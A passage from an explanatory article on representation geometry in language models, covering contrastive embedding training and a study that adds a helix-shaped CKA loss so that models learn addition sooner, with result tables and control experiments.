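| "Recovering a forgotten login" (the partner) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| "How do I reset my watch?" | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| "A recipe for leek soup" | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.0000003 |

As with the next-token loss, the pull on the partner is proportional to one minus its probability, and the push on each negative is proportional to that negative's probability. At a temperature of 0.02, the push on the watch question is about 440,000 times as strong as the push on the soup recipe. If a training step raises the partner's cosine to 0.61 and lowers the watch question's to 0.55, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.05.

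Current models use temperatures this low. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses 0.02, and *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models for scientific text, uses 0.01. Training then depends heavily on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the partner, and some of these may be unlabelled correct answers. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which searches images of document pages, therefore accepts a negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the partner's.

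Developers decide which texts count as related when they choose the training pairs. Training on question-answer pairs brings a question close to its answer, while training on paraphrase pairs brings it close to other wordings of the same question. Tehenan (2025), in *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings*, argues that the trained dot products approximate the pointwise mutual information of two sentences, up to scaling and a constant. Word2vec's dot products do the same for words. The geometry still comes from the statistics of the data, but here developers have chosen the data to shape it.

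The contrastive loss also constrains much of the geometry that the next-token loss leaves free. If the desert and rainforest contexts were negatives for each other, the rescaling that left every prediction unchanged would raise a contrastive loss.

### How contrastive training changes the space

A next-token model may give similar context vectors to two texts on different subjects because they can continue in the same way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a merger and one about an operation, both ending in "done". A contrastive loss would push their vectors apart if the two sentences were a negative pair.

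Zhang and colleagues also compared several ways of using Qwen-3 8B to turn a text into a vector, scoring them on 14 tasks such as search, clustering and judging similarity. Some of the methods use value vectors, which attention averages when it moves information between positions.

| Vector for the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of final-layer activations | 28.0 |
| Average of value vectors from five layers | 51.6 |
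| Attention output after a prompt asking for one word | 56.8 |
| Average of final-layer activations after contrastive training | 61.4 |

Most of the improvement is available without contrastive training. The next-token model already had much of the information about what the texts mean, but the cosine similarity between its final-layer activations was a poor measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Contrastive training makes it a useful one.

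Contrastive training often spreads the vectors out as well. In *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis*, a 2026 study of ancient languages, it lowered the average cosine between random Latin sentences from 0.46 to 0.26. Training a model to reconstruct sentences raised the average to 0.67. This also moved matching passages closer together, but only because it moved all passages closer together. *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that contrastive training on text alone even spread out a model's vectors for images, sound and video.

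The effect is not universal. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) measured the vectors of single words in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Contrastive training without labelled pairs made the vectors less alike on average, but training with labelled pairs made them more alike. A wider spread also doesn't guarantee better retrieval. Two models in the Latin study both had an average cosine of 0.60 but were at opposite ends of the retrieval ranking.

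*LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on labelled pairs creates a new space that doesn't match the one in which the model represents its answers. For a harmful request, the new vector represents the harmful intent, whereas the model's own answer would be a refusal. The paper's alternative leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to predict the embedding of the model's answer. With Qwen-3 8B, this method averaged 61.9 on 41 tasks, compared with 56.8 for the embedding model that served as its teacher. Two texts can therefore be "close" because they say similar things or because a model would answer them similarly.

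Vectors from contrastively trained models keep some connection to the vocabulary. *Text2Token* (2025) mapped these vectors back to tokens and found high probabilities for key words in the text. For one text that mentioned a djembe, "drum" was among the likely tokens.

The starting model matters too, even when the loss explicitly rewards closeness. Chan and colleagues gave the same contrastive training to several language models and to versions of them already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The two models in each pair ended up with nearly the same scores and similar overall geometries, although their local neighbourhoods still differed. But the base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 53.5 on a multilingual benchmark, while its fine-tuned version scored 41.5.

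### Using a helix as a training target

Contrastive training specifies which texts should be close, but not what shape a set of concepts should form. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) specifies the shape with a second loss. Trained models represent numbers on a helix and use it to add, so Hong, Ma and Zhao asked whether a model would learn addition sooner if the second loss pulled its representations of numbers onto a helix from early in training.

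Their loss uses linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares two arrangements of the same items. For each arrangement, we subtract the average vector and put the dot products of all pairs of items into a table, K. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = ⟨K_model, K_target⟩ / (‖K_model‖ ‖K_target‖)

It equals 1 if one arrangement is a shifted, rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. For example, the target might space spring, summer, autumn and winter evenly around a circle.

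| Arrangement in the model | CKA | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The same circle, turned or enlarged | 1 | 0 |
| Four equally long vectors at right angles | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| A circle with summer and autumn swapped | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The wrong circle scores worse than an arrangement with no order at all. (With a thousand numbers and a helix as the target, vectors at right angles would score only about 0.1.)

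Hong and colleagues add this to the usual loss:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (1 − CKA) over the chosen layers

The constant λ sets the strength of the added term, which they call a manifold prior. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the target is the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described, with an extra circle of period 1,000. As a control, they shuffled the target, assigning its points to the numbers in random order. The shuffled helix has the same shape and number of dimensions, but 46 might get the point that belongs to 803.

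### Results for addition

In the main experiment, the models trained on 300 million tokens of web text, with one addition problem at the end of every sequence. These problems made up 2% of the tokens. From 5% to 40% of the way through training, the helix loss acted on the numbers in the problems. The table shows accuracy on problems that were not in the training data, averaged over all of training and over eight runs. Each version used its best learning rate.

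| Parameters | Without the helix loss | With the helix loss |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |

When addition problems made up 7% of the tokens, the helix loss helped in every paired run at nine sizes from 53 million to 1.07 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 23 to 36 points. The largest model's average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 89.4%.

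These figures average accuracy over training, so they depend on how early a model learns as well as how accurate it finally becomes. When Hong and colleagues trained the smallest model on four times as many tokens, every run without the helix loss eventually reached 90% accuracy, but accuracy averaged over training was 68.7% without the loss and 85.1% with it. The helix loss therefore mainly makes the model learn sooner, which matters most when data are scarce.

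The shuffled helix gave no such benefit. In the 53-million-parameter model, it lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points with 2% arithmetic and by 23.6 points with 7%. Adding a loss of this kind is therefore not enough unless it assigns each number the right point. But a shuffled helix imposes a wrong geometry, so the comparison doesn't show how much a neutral extra loss would change accuracy.

In one comparison, the helix loss also worked better when it started shortly after training began. The loss acted on numbers in ordinary web text and always stopped at 40% of training. Models reached 90% accuracy after 86 million tokens when the loss started at 5% of training, and after 126 million when it started at the first step. Starting at the first step also worsened the prediction of ordinary text about eight times as much as starting at 5%.

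Even with the better timing and the best learning rates, the helix loss raised the next-token loss on ordinary text by 0.6–0.9% after 300 million tokens, though the increase was too small to detect after 1.2 billion. So the helix made the small models better at addition without making them better at predicting text overall. Little of their text contains sums, so building this geometry quickly does little to reduce the next-token loss.

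### Where an added geometry does not help

The helix suits addition but not multiplication. On the circle for the last digit, adding 3 is always the same turn, but the turn for multiplying by 3 depends on the starting digit. Going from 1 to 3 is a turn of 72 degrees, and going from 2 to 6 is a turn of 144 degrees.

Hong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an early copy of OLMo-2-7B, saved after 42 billion tokens of pretraining, on three operations at once.

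| Operation | Change in accuracy with the helix loss |
|---|---|
| Addition | +13.0 points |
| Subtraction | +18.9 points |
| Multiplication | −11.8 points |

Part of the harm seems to come from constraining the activations at all, not only from the mismatch in shape. In separate tests, every target tried at full strength lowered accuracy on multiplication in its training format. This included logarithms, even though they turn multiplication into addition. Shuffled targets did the most harm. At a twentieth of the strength, accuracy neither fell nor rose.

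A loss can also change a model's geometry without improving its performance. In *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, Brett (2026) trained a finished Qwen model for 200 more steps with an added loss term that pushes apart the vectors of likely next tokens. The median gap between the two highest logits grew by 28%, but average scores on six benchmarks stayed about the same.

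To test their method beyond numbers, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on tasks from 36 domains, starting from two saved copies of the model. The target shapes included circles for cycles, lines for ordered lists, spheres for places and trees for families of animals. The activations came close to the target in every run, with a CKA of at least 0.91, so a failure to impose the shape doesn't explain any lack of benefit.

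Ten of the 72 combinations of domain and saved copy showed robust gains. In eight of them, the task was to say which of two items is closer to a third, and the target's coordinates implied at least 99% of the answers, just as a map shows which of two cities is closer to a third. The other two gains were 41.6 points for numbers and 21.6 points for months, where the target didn't contain the answers. Each of these domains gained robustly from only one of the two copies. The targets were hand-made and sometimes crude, so better shapes might help in other domains.

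### Geometry before skill

Hong and colleagues also tracked the geometry and the skill through ordinary pretraining, using checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They measured the geometry by how well a linear map could recover an item's target coordinates from activations for prompts such as "The month of March". They tested the skill by asking the model to step forward through a sequence, such as naming the month three months after March. The table shows when each measure reached half of its final level.

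| | Geometry | Stepping through the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4–21 billion tokens | 84–210 billion tokens |
| Months | 4–21 billion tokens | 630 billion–3.9 trillion tokens |

The geometry of the months was already well developed for most of the time before the model could do calendar arithmetic. If the model had learned the arrangement in order to do the arithmetic, we would expect the two to develop together. The timing therefore counts against calendar arithmetic as the reason the arrangement forms, as does the circle of months in word-embedding models.

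It doesn't rule out every use. Early in training, a model could already benefit from giving January and February similar vectors, because both often occur near words about winter. The skill could also influence training before it shows up in the scores. A partly formed mechanism might raise the probability of "June" from 2% to 10%, which lowers the loss even though the model still gives the wrong answer.

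Hong and colleagues found that coordinates for a wrong shape were often almost as easy to recover from the activations as coordinates for the right one. The early result therefore shows that the activations contain information about the order of the months, but not that the months are arranged in a clean ring.

### Does the added loss supply a geometry or teach the task?

The addition results can be read in two ways. The next-token loss may be slow to arrange numbers in a useful geometry, in which case the model could learn to add much sooner if they were better arranged. Or the added loss may help because it gives the model information about the task that it would otherwise have to learn from examples, and the helix is just one way to provide that information.

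The second reading clearly applies to some of the results. Hong and colleagues also pretrained models with six targets at once, for numbers, physical dimensions, cities, countries and two small mathematical structures. Accuracy rose on all six, in models of up to 1.07 billion parameters. But all the targets except the helix encode the answers, so these gains mainly show that a model can use structure supplied by the loss.

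The helix contains no sums, and several experiments suggest that it doesn't provide answers indirectly either. In one, Hong and colleagues left 15 numbers out of all the addition problems used for fine-tuning, then tested the model on problems that contained those numbers.

| Helix loss | Accuracy on problems with the left-out numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.2% |
| On all numbers except those 15 | 24.6% |
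| On all numbers | 29.3% |

Most of the gain remained even though the helix loss never acted on the numbers in question. It also helped in pretraining when it acted only on numbers in web text and never on an addition problem. But when the researchers imposed a helix of the correct sum at the position where the model predicts the answer, average accuracy fell from 63.9% to 31.9%. If the method worked by revealing answers, it should have worked best there.

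But the helix does give the model information about each number's value. OLMo-2's tokeniser treats every number up to 999 as one token, so nothing in the input shows that 47 is 4 tens and 7 units. When Hong and colleagues split numbers into single digits, a model without the helix loss reached 90% accuracy 6.6 times sooner, about as fast as the best version with whole-number tokens. Adding the helix loss to the single-digit model helped little.

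Another experiment shows the same thing more directly. The researchers kept some three-digit numbers out of every training arithmetic problem, so they appeared only in web text. Without the helix loss, models solved at most about 11% of problems containing held-out numbers from 700 to 999. With a helix loss on the input embeddings until the end of training, they solved 99%. When the researchers gave a number another number's coordinates, the models in seven of eight runs nearly always answered as if it were that other number.

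The exact shape matters less than this information. A target with one circle for each digit averaged 84.9% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the full helix. In a simpler task, a code that only marks a number's tens digit and units digit gave 75–85% of the helix's gain. In that code, 47 is as close to 41 as to 46, because it shares only its tens digit with each. So most of the benefit doesn't require neighbouring numbers to be especially close. However, the code contains nearly all the dimensions of the helix, so a model could still derive the circles from it.

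Shape still makes some difference. The full helix did better than the digit code in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and adding noise to the helix steadily reduced its benefit. Hong and colleagues also built a target that contained the helix's repeating waves but didn't let a linear probe tell the digits apart, and it gave no gain. This intervention supports the distinction Fu and colleagues drew between having waves and being able to tell digits apart.

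A regular helix seems to matter more for learning addition than for doing it. Moving the activations of trained models onto the ideal helix never improved accuracy by more than about two percentage points, while moving them to the point for a wrong number could reduce accuracy from 49% to 2%. The fully trained OLMo-2-7B has a CKA of about 0.76 with the ideal helix, even though its accuracy on two-digit addition is close to 100%.

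For addition, the controls therefore support a combination of the two readings. With whole-number tokens and few examples, ordinary training is slow to arrange numbers usefully. The helix loss speeds this up, mostly by teaching the model each number's digits, which it could also learn in other ways. To separate the information from the geometry, researchers could add sentences such as "47 is 4 tens and 7 units" to the training text, without any geometric loss. If the model then learned addition as quickly as it does with the helix loss, the information alone would explain the gain.
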